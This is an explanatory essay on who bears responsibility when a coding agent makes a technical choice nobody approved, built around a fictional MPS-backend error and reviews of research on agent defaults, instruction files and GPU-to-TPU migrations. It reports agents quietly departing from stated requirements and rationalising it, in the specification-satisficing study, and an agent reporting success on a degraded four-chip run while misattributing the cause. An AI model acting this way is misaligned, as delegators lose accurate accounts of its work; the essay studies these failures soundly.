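# Who is responsible when a coding agent makes a technical choice nobody approved

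## The delegated project and the choice nobody specified

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read files, write code, run commands and act on the results. People now give such agents whole software projects. The person who gives the task (the delegator) describes what the program should do and leaves most of the technical details unstated. The agent decides these details as it works, such as which library to use, how to store the data and what hardware to run on. Sometimes one of these decisions makes the result wrong, and it is unclear who should be held responsible for a choice that no person made.

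The practice has spread quickly. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source code, has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

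### A constructed example

In this fictional case, a researcher at a university laboratory wants to know how accurately a small image classifier labels photographs that were not used to train it. She asks a coding agent on her laptop to write a training script, run it and report the accuracy. She specifies the dataset and the type of model, but not the hardware. The agent finds that the laptop has an Apple graphics chip (a GPU), writes the script to train the model there through a software layer called MPS, and starts it. No error message appears, and the agent reports success and gives the accuracy without mentioning the GPU. A colleague reads the script and the draft paper, asks for no changes, and the paper comes out.

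Some months later, a reader runs the same script on a different machine and gets an accuracy three percentage points higher. The laboratory repeats the training several times on the laptop's ordinary processor, the CPU, and also gets the higher figure. The cause is a fault in MPS that made one operation return slightly wrong numbers on the laptop's graphics chip without raising an error. Programmers call this a silent failure because the program appears to have worked.

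Nobody told the agent to use MPS, and nobody knew about it in time to agree. An unapproved choice is a technical decision that an agent makes and that no human requested or knowingly accepted. The error made the researcher's work look worse than it was, so nobody involved had anything to gain from it, and suspicions of cheating don't complicate the question of responsibility.

### What the agent does with a task

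A language model on its own can only produce text. The program around it, which engineers call the harness, gives it tools and feeds the result of each tool back to it. Anthropic's user guide *How Claude Code works* divides the work into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In the example, the agent first lists the project's files and checks which libraries and chips the laptop has. Then it writes the script and runs it. If the script crashes, the agent reads the error, edits the file and runs it again. A long task can involve dozens of such steps, with each result informing the next step. OpenAI's Codex CLI also runs on the user's machine, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) likewise presents it as a loop.

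According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent in an ordinary session stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and the user then checks the work by hand. The agent can react to a crash, but it can't tell that accuracy is three percentage points too low unless somebody has supplied a figure to compare against. A script that runs to the end and prints a plausible accuracy looks finished, both to the agent and to a user in a hurry.

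The makers of these tools also intend users to leave details to the agent. Anthropic's advice is "delegate, don't dictate." It tells users to give the agent context and direction, as they would a capable colleague, and trust it with the details. They don't need to specify which files to read or which commands to run.

I would expect a capable colleague to ask questions, though, and that is where the comparison gets shaky.

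*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a "fast" database query. A colleague will probably ask how fast, and under what workload, but an agent may fill the gap with its own assumption and return code that appears to answer the request. One practitioner interviewed for the paper said the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". The paper adds that once the code exists, it is hard to tell which assumptions came from the developer and which from the agent. An agent can be built to ask instead, and Claude Code, for example, includes a tool for asking the user questions.

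How much the user sees depends on the settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In plan mode, it proposes a plan without editing the source files. In auto mode, the default in the terminal in recent versions, a second program called a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky instead of asking the user. Training a model on the laptop's own GPU deletes nothing and sends no data off the machine, so such a classifier is unlikely to block it.

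Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecture Without Architects* that agents make decisions about frameworks, databases and deployment in seconds and leave no record of them. The claim about records is a little too strong for Claude Code, which saves every message, tool use and result in a file on the user's machine. The researcher could open that file and find where the agent started using MPS, but the file might well not include a reason or any sign that the agent had considered the CPU.

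### Why one program can run on several GPU backends

A GPU does many small calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic of neural networks. Chips from different makers need different instructions, so a program uses each kind of chip through a software layer called a GPU backend. The main backends are easiest to tell apart by which maker's chips they support.

CUDA is NVIDIA's platform, and ROCm is AMD's open-source platform, described in *HIP (ROCm) semantics* (2021), part of the manual for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch. MPS (Metal Performance Shaders) is Apple's. Apple's *Accelerated PyTorch training on Mac* describes its kernels, small routines that each carry out one operation on the chip, as fine-tuned for each family of Apple GPU. No single chip maker owns Vulkan, and IREE's *GPU deployment using Vulkan* lists AMD, ARM, Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm among the companies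 whose GPUs support it. XLA is a compiler, so it works at a different level from the others. OpenXLA, the project behind it, explains that XLA takes models from PyTorch and similar libraries and optimises them for GPUs, CPUs and other accelerators.

One program can run on several of these because its author rarely writes instructions for a specific chip. She writes "multiply these two tables of numbers", and the library runs a routine that does this on whatever device holds the data. According to PyTorch's *MPS backend* (2026), switching to an Apple GPU only requires moving the model and its data to a device named `mps`. In Hugging Face's robotics library, users choose the training backend with one command-line option (*LeRobot documentation*). llama.cpp, a program for running language models, supports NVIDIA, AMD and Apple chips, as well as Vulkan, in one code base.

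The script often names no backend. PyTorch's *torch.accelerator* (2024) documents a common interface to CUDA, MPS and Intel's equivalent, XPU, and PyTorch's beginner tutorial uses it to select whichever accelerator is available, or the CPU if there is none. The same file then trains through CUDA on a workstation and through MPS on the researcher's laptop. If the agent had copied that line, it would have chosen a rule for selecting the backend, and the laptop's hardware would have determined which backend was used. The tutorial also prints the name of the device, which discloses the selection, though only to someone who reads the output.

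Even a script that names its backend can mislead. PyTorch deliberately reuses the `cuda` interface for AMD chips so that existing programs need little or no change. On an AMD machine, the device is still called `cuda`, the names `rocm` and `hip` are invalid, and the usual check for an available GPU returns the same result as on an NVIDIA machine. A colleague who reads "cuda" in a script can't infer that the program ran on an NVIDIA chip. PyTorch also warns that numerical results can differ between AMD's MI300 and NVIDIA's hardware in one reduced-precision format.

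Only some of these options were practical for the agent in the example. The laptop has no NVIDIA or AMD chip. Vulkan was a poor candidate for training, since PyTorch's *Vulkan Backend* describes a tool for running models, with a focus on Android phones' GPUs. That left using MPS, using the CPU, or asking the researcher about another machine. Following the beginner tutorial's rule would have led to MPS, so the choice was ordinary.

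### Left open, contrary to an instruction, or accepted

In the example, the instructions didn't specify the hardware. The agent had to run the script on something, and any choice would have gone beyond what the researcher had asked for.

Suppose instead that she had written "train this on the laboratory's NVIDIA server", and the agent, unable to reach the server, had used the laptop. The wrong figure would be the same, but the agent's choice would now contradict an instruction. This can happen without defiance if the agent has lost the instruction. Anthropic explains that when a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, Claude Code condenses it into a summary, and detailed instructions from early on may disappear. The company tells users to put lasting rules in a project file called CLAUDE.md. A researcher who typed her rule into the conversation still gave the instruction,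 so people could argue about whether the fault lies with her use of the tool or with its design.

It is not always clear whether a user has given an instruction or left a gap. One practitioner told Claudino and colleagues that their team writes "must" rather than "should" because the agent may treat "should" as optional. A user who writes "This should run on the NVIDIA server" may therefore mean it as an order, while the agent reads it as a preference. A stated purpose can also imply a requirement. If the researcher had asked the agent to reproduce a result that another group obtained through CUDA, she would not have named any hardware for her own run, but she could reasonably complain if the agent used MPS.

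In a third version, before writing anything, the agent proposes to train on the Apple GPU through MPS, and the researcher tells it to go ahead. The backend and the fault are the same, but she has now approved the choice, provided that she understood what she was agreeing to.

### The parties, and four senses of "responsible"

Five parties could have prevented the error or may have to deal with it:

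- The delegator is the researcher, who named no hardware and published the figure.
- The reviewer is the colleague who read the script and the draft. A reviewer can also be a stranger who checks a proposed change to an open-source project.
- The employer is the university. It decides which tools its staff may use and what checks a result must pass before publication.
- The maker of the model or tool trained the language model or built the harness, and these may be two different companies. The harness matters in its own right: Anthropic notes that Claude Code adds its own context to the conversation, so that the agent may follow a rule the user never wrote.
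- The author of the library wrote the faulty operation. Here that could mean PyTorch's developers or Apple, because PyTorch's MPS support relies on Apple's routines.

The dispute includes whether the agent itself belongs on the list. The answer depends on what "responsible" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

Causal responsibility means having made a difference to whether the error occurred. One can test for it by asking whether changing one thing would have prevented the error. If the agent had trained on the CPU, the accuracy would have been right, so its choice made a difference. But the accuracy would also have been right if the library's author had fixed the operation, or if the researcher had asked for the CPU. The agent's choice is therefore one of several causes, and the test does not rank them.

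Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome and put it right, whether or not one is to blame. In the example, it falls first on the researcher, whose name is on the paper. She has to tell the journal and correct the figure, even if everyone agrees that she could not have known about the fault. The agent can draft the correction, but it can't be accountable for it.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. There may be none here, because a figure that is too low can embarrass a laboratory without costing anyone money. If a company had paid the university to test the classifier and dropped a product because of the result, it would most naturally seek compensation from the university, with which it had a contract, even though the university neither picked MPS nor wrote the faulty code.

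To blame someone is to judge that they did wrong and can be held accountable for it. A party can cause the error, or have to correct the paper or pay for the loss, without being to blame. In the example, one party, several or none might be to blame, depending largely on facts the story leaves out, such as whether the researcher knew that backends can give different results and whether the library's author had already received a report of the fault.

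## How coding agents settle what the instructions leave open

The agent in the example could easily have arrived at MPS by following common PyTorch code. An agent's choice of framework, database or program structure is harder to trace. Researchers have mostly studied these harder-to-trace choices, in web applications and business software, so any conclusion about GPU backends drawn from their results is an inference.

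### Five mechanisms and one chatbot

Konrad and colleagues surveyed six coding tools and identified five mechanisms by which a technical decision can enter a program without anyone reviewing it:

- Model selection: different language models write differently structured code, so a user who picks another model from a menu also changes the program.
- Task decomposition: the agent splits a job into parts, sometimes for sub-agents that work on separate files, and the split shapes the program's modules.
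- Default configuration: developers can write rules for the agent, but they have to set them up themselves. Without rules, the agent falls back on patterns from its training data.
- Scaffolding: a template for a new project comes with a framework, a database and a login system that the template's author picked. An agent that generates a whole project from one prompt makes all these choices at once.
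- Integration protocols: the tool determines how the finished program connects to outside services. Some tools follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, while older ones write the connection to a particular service into the code.

At least three of these could have led the agent to use MPS. Another model might have written a script that uses the CPU, the project had no rule about hardware, and a script based on PyTorch's tutorial would have included its rule for selecting a device. Different people could have intervened in each case. The researcher could have written a hardware rule or switched models, but whoever wrote the tutorial had chosen its device rule before she began.

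Konrad and colleagues also had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times, with default settings and no shared context. In the first prompt, they asked for a chatbot that answers product questions from a list of frequently asked questions, and the agent wrote 141 lines of code. In the second, they asked for replies in a fixed, machine-readable structure and a check that each reply fits it, and the agent wrote 472 lines. In the third, they gave the chatbot tools for searching a knowledge base, looking up an account and passing the conversation to a human. The agent wrote 827 lines for this version, which was the only one with a database, SQLite.

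The team offers this as an illustration rather than experimental proof, and ran each prompt only once. It says that only the wording of the prompt varied, but the second and third prompts also asked for features that the first did not. Any chatbot with tools needs code to run them. The database is a better example of an open choice, because the third prompt, in the short form that the paper gives, doesn't mention storage. All three versions used the same web framework, Express, which none of the prompts named.

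### The tools an agent picks by default

Checking whether such picks are consistent requires asking many times. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 100 prompts in four newly started projects, three in JavaScript or TypeScript and one in Python. The prompts covered 20 categories of tool without naming any product, such as "i need a database, what should i use" and "add user authentication". Ong and Vikati used three models, repeated each run three times and reset the project after every prompt. Not every prompt suited every project, so they collected 2,430 responses, and they could identify a main pick in 2,073 of them.

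In some categories, the models picked the same tool almost every time. GitHub Actions, which runs a project's tests whenever the code changes, accounted for 94% of the picks in its category, and the payment service Stripe accounted for 91% in its own. Redux, a well-known library for managing an application's state, was never the main pick in 88 responses. The models mentioned it 23 times, so it was evidently in their training data.

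Claude Code's choices depended heavily on the existing project. To put a program online, it always picked Vercel in the JavaScript projects, but picked Railway 82% of the time in the Python project. It never made Express, the framework in all three of Konrad and colleagues' chatbots, its main pick, probably because most of Ong and Vikati's projects already had a framework. Rephrasing a request mattered less, and the pick stayed the same about 76% of the time. Changing the language of the request may matter more. Ong and Vikati's company, Amplifying, later compared Claude with two Chinese models and found that the same questions produced different choices in English and Chinese.

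Claude Code often wrote a component itself instead of picking a product. It did this in 252 picks, or 12%, more often than it chose any single tool. In the Python project, it wrote its own login code every time. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the picks they had classified this way and judged about 80% of them to be genuine. Home-made components are harder to review than products, because a reviewer can look up a product's known faults but has to read home-made login code line by line.

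Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, explains the defaults mainly by training data. (A stack is the set of tools a program is built on.) The system prompts of Claude Code and Codex, the standing instructions their makers give the model, name no frameworks. Claude Code's prompt tells the agent to follow the project's existing patterns, but a new project has few or none, so the model tends to choose the tools that were most common in its training data. As evidence, Ong notes that the choices stay stable when prompts are reworded, and that a newer model, Opus 4.6, picked the recent database library Drizzle over the older Prisma in all 29 relevant responses.

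This is plausible, but the data can't establish it. A model that had good reasons to prefer Drizzle would produce the same figures, and Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot separate a tool's quality from its frequency in the training data. Claude Code also extracted the picks from its own responses, which could have biased the counts. Amplifying sells benchmarks of this kind to the makers of developer tools, who have an interest in hearing that agents decide which products succeed. Ong's article also overstates one of the headline claims. It gives custom code as the top pick in 12 of the 20 categories, but the original breakdown shows it appearing in 12 and leading in three.

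None of the 20 categories covers GPU backends. If training data has the same influence on that choice, an agent will lean towards the backend that appears most often in published code, unless the machine can't run it, as the laptop couldn't run CUDA. The prompts also differ from the researcher's task, because somebody who asks "what should i use" knows there is a choice to make and reads the answer. The figures therefore show which options the agent favours, but not how often it settles something the user never thought about. In 136 responses, it asked a clarifying question instead of picking.

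### How far instructions change the structure

Konrad and colleagues changed the features along with the prompt, but Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, kept the features fixed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 made the same 60 changes, one after another, to each of two versions of an application for a veterinary clinic. In the Spring version, each new business rule goes into existing code that handles the request, while in the OfficeFloor version, each rule becomes a separate function that the agent adds to a chain.

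The experiment tested the agent under five conditions. In one, the agent received only the request. Three others added either a paragraph asking for well-structured code, an automatic quality check that could trigger a rewrite, or the exact formula the experiment used to score structure. In the last, a second agent reviewed each change and the first one acted on the review. Ten runs of every combination produced 6,000 implementations.

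Sagenschneider measured how much a property moved by taking the highest average among the conditions, subtracting the lowest, and dividing by the mean of those averages:

spread = (highest − lowest) / mean

The total complexity of the finished programs hardly depended on the condition. Four measures of it varied by 7% to 20% across both versions and all five conditions. The condition did affect where the complexity went, mostly in the Spring version. There, 34% of all changes landed in a single file when the agent had only the bare request, compared with 12% when it had the formula. Across the four conditions without a reviewer, the spread of this share was 110% in the Spring version but only 11% in the OfficeFloor version, where the share was already about 11% with no instruction. Only the reviewing agent changed the OfficeFloor share much, raising it to 15%.

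An instruction about structure can have a large effect, but the program the agent is working on may limit that effect. This fits Ong and Vikati's finding that the project mattered more than the phrasing. It also means that a delegator who hands over an existing project has already settled many questions through its code, whether or not she thought about them.

Sagenschneider, who is affiliated with OfficeFloor, selected the eleven measures of placement on which the paper's main claim rests. On those measures, the Spring version moved between 2.7 and 10 times as much as the other version, but the median ratio across all 200 measures was 1.38. Reorganising the code may also have made it less reliable. Late in the runs with the formula, the Spring version passed every accumulated test at only 3% of the checkpoints, against 27% with the bare request, even though each new rule worked when the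 agent added it. That count is somewhat unfair to the agent because it includes two tests that Sagenschneider considers under-determined.

### Considering the right option and dropping it

Where the instructions are silent, an agent has to choose something. It is more troubling when they are clear and the agent talks itself out of them. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, call this specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's word for taking an option that is good enough. Their definition has three conditions:

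- The agent considers an option that meets a stated requirement.
- It commits to another option that it has considered, and that option does not meet the requirement.
- It accepts the second option, for a reason that does not follow from the task description.

One example comes from cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. The agent was asked to let users supply new data to repair fields that had failed to convert, "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted. It first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would have met the requirement. It then switched to merging all the new data with the original input, because this kept some error messages that the task didn't require. The merge could overwrite fields that had already converted. In its reasoning, the agent called the result "arguably not 'preserving',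 but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

An agent that has accepted such a choice does not treat it as a mistake, so asking it to look for mistakes may not help. Wang and Zhang's method, SATISFIX, interrupts the agent just before it writes code and sends it a message under the name of the task's maintainers. To help them revise the description, the agent is asked to report where it concluded that it could handle a requirement differently, what it chose, and why. A second message withdraws the pretence, and the agent then checks each reported choice against the original description.

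On 113 long programming tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 (54%), and one running on DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 105 (93%). Wang and Zhang sorted the reasons into four types. The examples in the table are made up.

| Reason | Example | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another reading of the requirement | "The NVIDIA server" means any machine with a GPU | 36 | 77 |
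| Some cases won't arise | Nobody will run this on a laptop, so it needn't work there | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version will do | One training run is enough, although the task asks for five | 19 | 32 |
| Two requirements conflict | The server is busy and the result is due tonight | 13 | 23 |

These rates count what the agents reported before writing any code, sometimes while still undecided, so neither 54% nor 93% is the share of tasks in which an agent disobeys. Two language models labelled the reports, and a human checked only the cases where they disagreed. Reporting such a choice was also not a sign that the task would go wrong. Without SATISFIX, the GPT-5.6-Luna agent passed 47% of the tasks in which it had reported one and 41% of the others.

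SATISFIX's effect on pass rates is better evidence that the problem is real. It raised the average pass rate from 44.3% to 50.2% with GPT-5.6-Luna and from 53.3% to 57.1% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. With GPT-5.6-Luna, nearly all the improvement came in the tasks with reported choices. When Wang and Zhang asked the agent to review its plan for mistakes instead, the average pass rate was 44.2%, about the same as with no intervention. A delegator may likewise learn little by asking an agent whether it followed instructions.

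The researcher's agent did not satisfice, because she had stated no hardware requirement for it to depart from. In the version where she asks for the NVIDIA server, the agent would have satisficed if it had considered waiting for the server and then decided that any GPU would do. If the instruction had been lost when Claude Code condensed the conversation, the agent would not have been satisficing, because it would no longer have had a requirement to consider, though the paper would contain the same wrong figure.

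### Does writing more down help?

To leave fewer gaps, many projects now have an instruction file that the agent loads at the start of every session, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md, which several tools share. The file can contain commands for running the tests, a description of the project's layout and rules about what the agent may use.

The measured benefit of context files is small. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents on real programming tasks, with and without these files. Every kind of file increased the cost and the number of steps. Developer-written files raised the success rate slightly and files written by a language model lowered it slightly, but neither difference was statistically significant. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no gain in correctness from general style guides and architectural notes in three Python projects,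 though the experiment could not rule out a gain smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an average effect of zero may hide helpful and harmful effects that cancel each other out across a mix of tasks. A more basic difficulty for the question of responsibility is that these experiments measured whether the code passed its tests. If the researcher's file had contained the rule "Train only on the NVIDIA server", an agent could have obeyed it every time without passing any more tests, and the rule would still have prevented the wrong figure. More encouragingly, the agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* generally followed the instructions in the files. The paper recommends limiting the files to specific instructions that the agent can't get from the code.

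A rule can also be wrong about the project. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code. Of 41,090 statements about the location of a file or folder, they estimate that only 2.2% were really wrong, about the same rate as in README files written for human readers.

Rules about which part of a program may use which other part did much worse. Of the 184 that Ghimire and Damian could check, the code already broke 33 (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Such a rule often describes the program the team wants. An agent that reads it then has to choose between following the file and following the code around it, and somebody can use whichever it didn't follow to call the choice unapproved.

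Developers can also write a fuller specification before the agent starts. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, described one design for a task-management program in five formats, from ordinary prose to TypeScript contracts, which list in code the operations each part must offer. Six models each built the program three times from each format, and a language model scored the results from 1 to 10. The format made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose average scores ranged from 8.33 to 8.50. It mattered more for weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented a third of the required operations from prose and all of them from the contracts. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had its worst average, 4.50, with the contracts, so no format was safest for every model. Three attempts per combination is also little evidence for choosing one.

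Canedo also ran three trials in which Sonnet received the list of features but no design. It built a working program with every required operation, but put everything into a simple structure with one shared data store. The average score fell from 8.42 to 5.08. Part of that drop came from the scoring, which rewarded a design the agent had never seen. The trials still show how an agent can meet every stated requirement and produce a program its owner would not have chosen.

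More detail can also make an agent perform worse. Canedo cites an experiment by Dente and colleagues in which additional architectural constraints lowered performance by 30 percentage points on average. A delegator therefore has to decide which details are worth stating, and Claudino and colleagues offer the most concrete guidance. Their EPIC framework collects 40 practices from the specifications of 114 open-source projects. Several deal directly with gaps by having writers mark undecided points with a label such as NEEDS CLARIFICATION, give limits as numbers, list the assumptions a requirement depends on, and state what should happen if one of them fails. Following these practices, the researcher might have written "Train with CUDA, and stop if no NVIDIA GPU is available".

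EPIC also advises keeping implementation decisions out of the description of what the product must do, except for technical constraints the product has to meet. A GPU backend could be either an implementation decision or such a constraint, depending on what the program is for.

Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits (recorded changes to the code) in the third of projects with the best specifications, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. Claudino and colleagues treat this as a reason for further study rather than as proof. The better-specified projects had a median of 12.5 contributors, against 3, and the researchers identified bug fixes by how the commit messages began, so the difference may partly reflect the habits of larger teams.

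All of these remedies depend on the delegator knowing what to write. The researcher could have ruled out MPS in one line, but only if she had known that a backend can change a result without an error message. A more general rule, such as "name the device in every report of a result", would have required less foresight. The agent could still have used MPS, but its report would have shown her the choice before she published the figure.

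## Errors that follow from a choice of GPU backend

If the agent's report names the device, the researcher can question the choice only if she knows how a backend can affect a run. A backend can slow the program down, shift the figures slightly or stop part of a model from learning, often without an error message.

### One line that selects the device

PyTorch's beginner tutorial selects the device like this:

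```python
device = torch.accelerator.current_accelerator().type if torch.accelerator.is_available() else "cpu"
```

On the researcher's laptop, this line gives `mps`. It checks whether an accelerator is available, but not whether the backend supports every operation in the script or computes each one correctly.

Simon (2025) explains in *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch* that PyTorch has a separate implementation of the same operation for each device, so a bug can affect one device but not another.

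Sometimes no line in the script selects the GPU backend. According to Hugging Face's *Apple Silicon*, the company's training tool, Trainer, detects an Apple chip and selects MPS automatically. If the agent had used Trainer, neither it nor the researcher would have written anything about hardware, and the colleague who read the script would have seen no device setting to question.

Automatic selection can also miss an accelerator that is newer than the library. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026), a coding agent moved research programs from NVIDIA GPUs to TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. One program depended on library versions that predated PyTorch's `tpu` device. When these versions found no CUDA device, they put the model and data on the CPU without any message. The agent noticed this and fixed it.

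### Slow runs: CPU fallback and repeated compilation

MPS lacks some of PyTorch's operations, and by default a script that needs one of them stops with an error. In the fast.ai forum thread *A guide to using your M-Series Mac GPU with PyTorch*, a user posted such an error for an operation that computes running totals. The temporary fix given in the message is to set `PYTORCH_ENABLE_MPS_FALLBACK=1`. With this setting, PyTorch runs unsupported operations on the CPU, according to its documentation.

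A coding agent may well follow that suggestion. The script then finishes, and the researcher never sees the one message from which she would have learned about MPS. Her accuracy figure should still be right, apart from small rounding differences. But if she had asked how fast the model trains on an Apple GPU, the answer would be misleading, because part of the work did not run on that GPU.

Number formats can cause a similar slowdown. The format bfloat16 stores a number in 16 bits instead of the usual 32, which should save memory and time. *The quagmire of LoRA training on MPS*, a blog post by cbowdon, reports that on an Apple M2 chip PyTorch often went back to 32 bits without notice, and training was about 20% slower than with 32 bits from the start. The post attributes the slowdown to these conversions but did not test this. It adds that an AI assistant will at this point suggest float16,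 another 16-bit format. Float16 can't hold numbers above 65,504, so switching to it may avoid the slowdown but produce wrong results.

Repeated compilation is mainly a problem on TPUs. PyTorch/XLA, which connects PyTorch to the XLA compiler, records the operations of a training step, compiles them together and reuses the compiled version for later steps of the same shape. Sentences vary in length, so if the program passes each batch of text at its natural length, XLA may have to compile again for every new length. The program still computes the right numbers, but Sun and colleagues found that compilation and related delays could make a step tens of times slower. In one project, evaluation took 6.5 seconds per batch, so the run would have taken 12 hours. The agent stopped it without being asked.

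### Different numbers: rounding and faulty operations

Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can affect the result. In the usual 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

Backends divide long sums among a chip's cores in different ways, so small differences between their results are normal. In *Discrepancy in sum of matrix on mps and cpu*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, one person who replied added up 10,000 random numbers in two orders and got totals about 0.000015 apart. The user who had asked the question was not convinced by this explanation. They had been counting non-zero values, and the counts changed when the model moved to the CPU. Because rounding often causes small discrepancies, it is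 tempting to blame it for others too.

A defect is different because the backend fails to do what the operation is supposed to do. Simon's case is a well-documented example in MPS. She was training a small two-layer network on a MacBook when its loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, stopped falling too early. One layer was learning normally, but the weights of the other, the encoder, had not changed at all.

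The encoder's weights had started as a copy of the other layer's weights with rows and columns swapped, so they were stored in memory in an unusual order. Two MPS operations could not write to memory in that order. They put their results in a temporary buffer, but the results never reached the weights.

Both operations belong to Adam, a common method for updating a model's weights. Adam starts from the gradients, numbers that indicate how to change each weight to reduce the loss, and keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares. In simplified form, it changes a weight by

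change = learning rate × average gradient / (√average squared gradient + 0.00000001)

The first faulty operation left the average squared gradient at zero. With the largest average gradient in Simon's encoder, about 196,000, and a learning rate of 0.001, the formula gives a change of about 19.6 billion, which would have visibly wrecked the model. But the operation that applies the change was also faulty and left the weights as they were, so the model merely seemed to learn badly. The same code updated the encoder correctly on the CPU.

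PyTorch 2.4 fixed both operations, but some operations that fill a table with random numbers still had the same defect in PyTorch 2.10 on macOS versions before 15. So whether it is safe to train through MPS can depend on the versions of PyTorch and macOS, which the researcher didn't specify either.

Code that is harmless on one backend can also cause errors on another. In *Different results, and -sometimes- all nans*, a PyTorch user describes running much the same program on CUDA for several years without getting invalid values. On MPS, the input was corrupt before it reached the model. The user traced this to an option that lets a program continue while it is still copying data to the device.

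A user has reported a gap similar to the three-point one in the constructed example. In *Keras on Mac (M4) is giving inconsistent results*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the user described training the same image classifier on two different NVIDIA GPUs and a Mac. Its test accuracy was 0.925 on both GPUs and 0.893 on the Mac. The program used the library Keras, which can run on top of JAX or TensorFlow, and the Mac result was the same with both. The user suspected Apple's Metal software but could not rule out Keras, and the post doesn't establish the cause.

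### Ten projects moved from GPUs to TPUs

Sun and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what happens when a coding agent changes an existing program's backend. They collected 148 PyTorch research projects and, from those that looked feasible, drew ten at random across several research areas. They asked Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5.5, to get one experiment from each project working on a single TPU, mostly through PyTorch/XLA. It also ran the original code on an NVIDIA GPU for comparison.

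The researchers judged each migration at five levels:

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| L0 | The experiment runs to the end on the TPU |
| L1 | How closely the final loss and the project's own metric match the original |
| L2 | The computation really runs on the TPU, without silent CPU fallback, repeated compilation or hidden errors |
| L3 | The main claim of the project's paper still holds, or, if the original code already misses it on the GPU, the TPU result matches the GPU run |
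| L4 | The migration reaches L3 and trains faster and more cheaply than on the GPU |

L1 is a measurement with no pass threshold, because no single tolerance can distinguish rounding differences from defects in every program. In the nine projects that finished, the GPU and TPU results differed by a median of 0.43%, and by less than 1% in seven. With only one run on each chip, differences that small could be due to chance.

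Eight of the ten projects reached L3, and three of those also reached L4. CoFi, a method for shrinking language models, stopped at L2, with 79.17% accuracy on the TPU compared with 82.60% on the GPU. BiLLM never completed a run. For three of the eight successful projects, the GPU runs had fallen short of the published results. In those cases, "preserved the project's goal" means that the TPU matched the lower GPU result.

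Of 70 attempts to run the programs, 53 (76%) failed, and 26 of those failures raised no error. Humans had to intervene an average of 2.4 times per project.

Repeated compilation and similar delays contributed to 13 failures. All 13 were silent, so half of the 26 silent failures involved a program that was too slow, not necessarily one that gave wrong results. Old library versions and code that assumed an NVIDIA chip also caused many failures, but these usually produced an error that showed the agent what to fix.

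The failures that changed the computation are more worrying. In one project, a library did not reload the best saved version of the model. In CoFi, the program kept using outdated copies of its parameters. Both programs ran to the end, and only a comparison with a run on the GPU exposed the problem.

These rates don't apply directly to the researcher's laptop. In all ten projects, people ordered the move to TPUs and the agent only had to make it work, so the study doesn't measure how often agents choose a backend unasked or how often such a choice goes wrong. Most of the code had also been written for NVIDIA chips, whereas the researcher's agent wrote a new script for the machine in front of it, which is probably easier.

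### Four chips and the order of two steps

In a separate case study, Sun and colleagues had the agent move the code for LoRA+ to one TPU chip and then to four. LoRA+ is a method for adapting a language model to a new task by training a small number of extra parameters. The original code reached 86.53% accuracy on the GPU, and the migrated code reached 86.54% on one chip. On four chips it reached 84.89%, below the 85.6% that the LoRA+ paper reports for plain LoRA, the older method that LoRA+ was meant to improve on. The program finished without an error or a warning, and the agent reported success.

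Every run trained on 32 examples per step. On four chips, the agent's code gave each chip eight examples, and each chip computed its own gradient. The program then had to average these gradients across the chips and clip them. Clipping shrinks any gradient above a set limit so that one unusual batch can't change the model too much. The GPU clipped the gradient of all 32 examples once. On the TPU, the project's old version of the accelerate library clipped each chip's gradient before averaging.

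With two chips, gradients of 4 and −2, and a limit of 1, the difference is easy to see:

- Averaging first gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1. This is within the limit, so clipping leaves it at 1.
- Clipping first turns 4 into 1 and −2 into −1, and their average is 0.

The weight moves only in the first case. With four chips, the result can even change sign. Gradients of −4, 1, 1 and 1 average to −0.25, but clipping first turns them into −1, 1, 1 and 1, which average to 0.5. If every gradient is already within the limit, the order makes no difference. Real gradients are long lists of numbers, which clipping shrinks in proportion, but the same problem arises.

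Sun and colleagues call the clipping a plausible explanation for the lower accuracy. They did not report a four-chip run with the order corrected, which would have tested this explanation. The agent blamed the TPU's lower numerical precision, although the one-chip run had the same precision and matched the GPU.

Comparing the settings before and after the migration would have shown the same batch size and clipping limit. The original project had no reason to specify whether clipping or averaging came first, because a program on a single GPU has nothing to average across chips. The move to four chips created that choice. If the clipping was the cause, the experimenters contributed by ordering four chips, the agent by splitting the batch, and the project's authors by pinning the old version of accelerate.

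### When another backend is better

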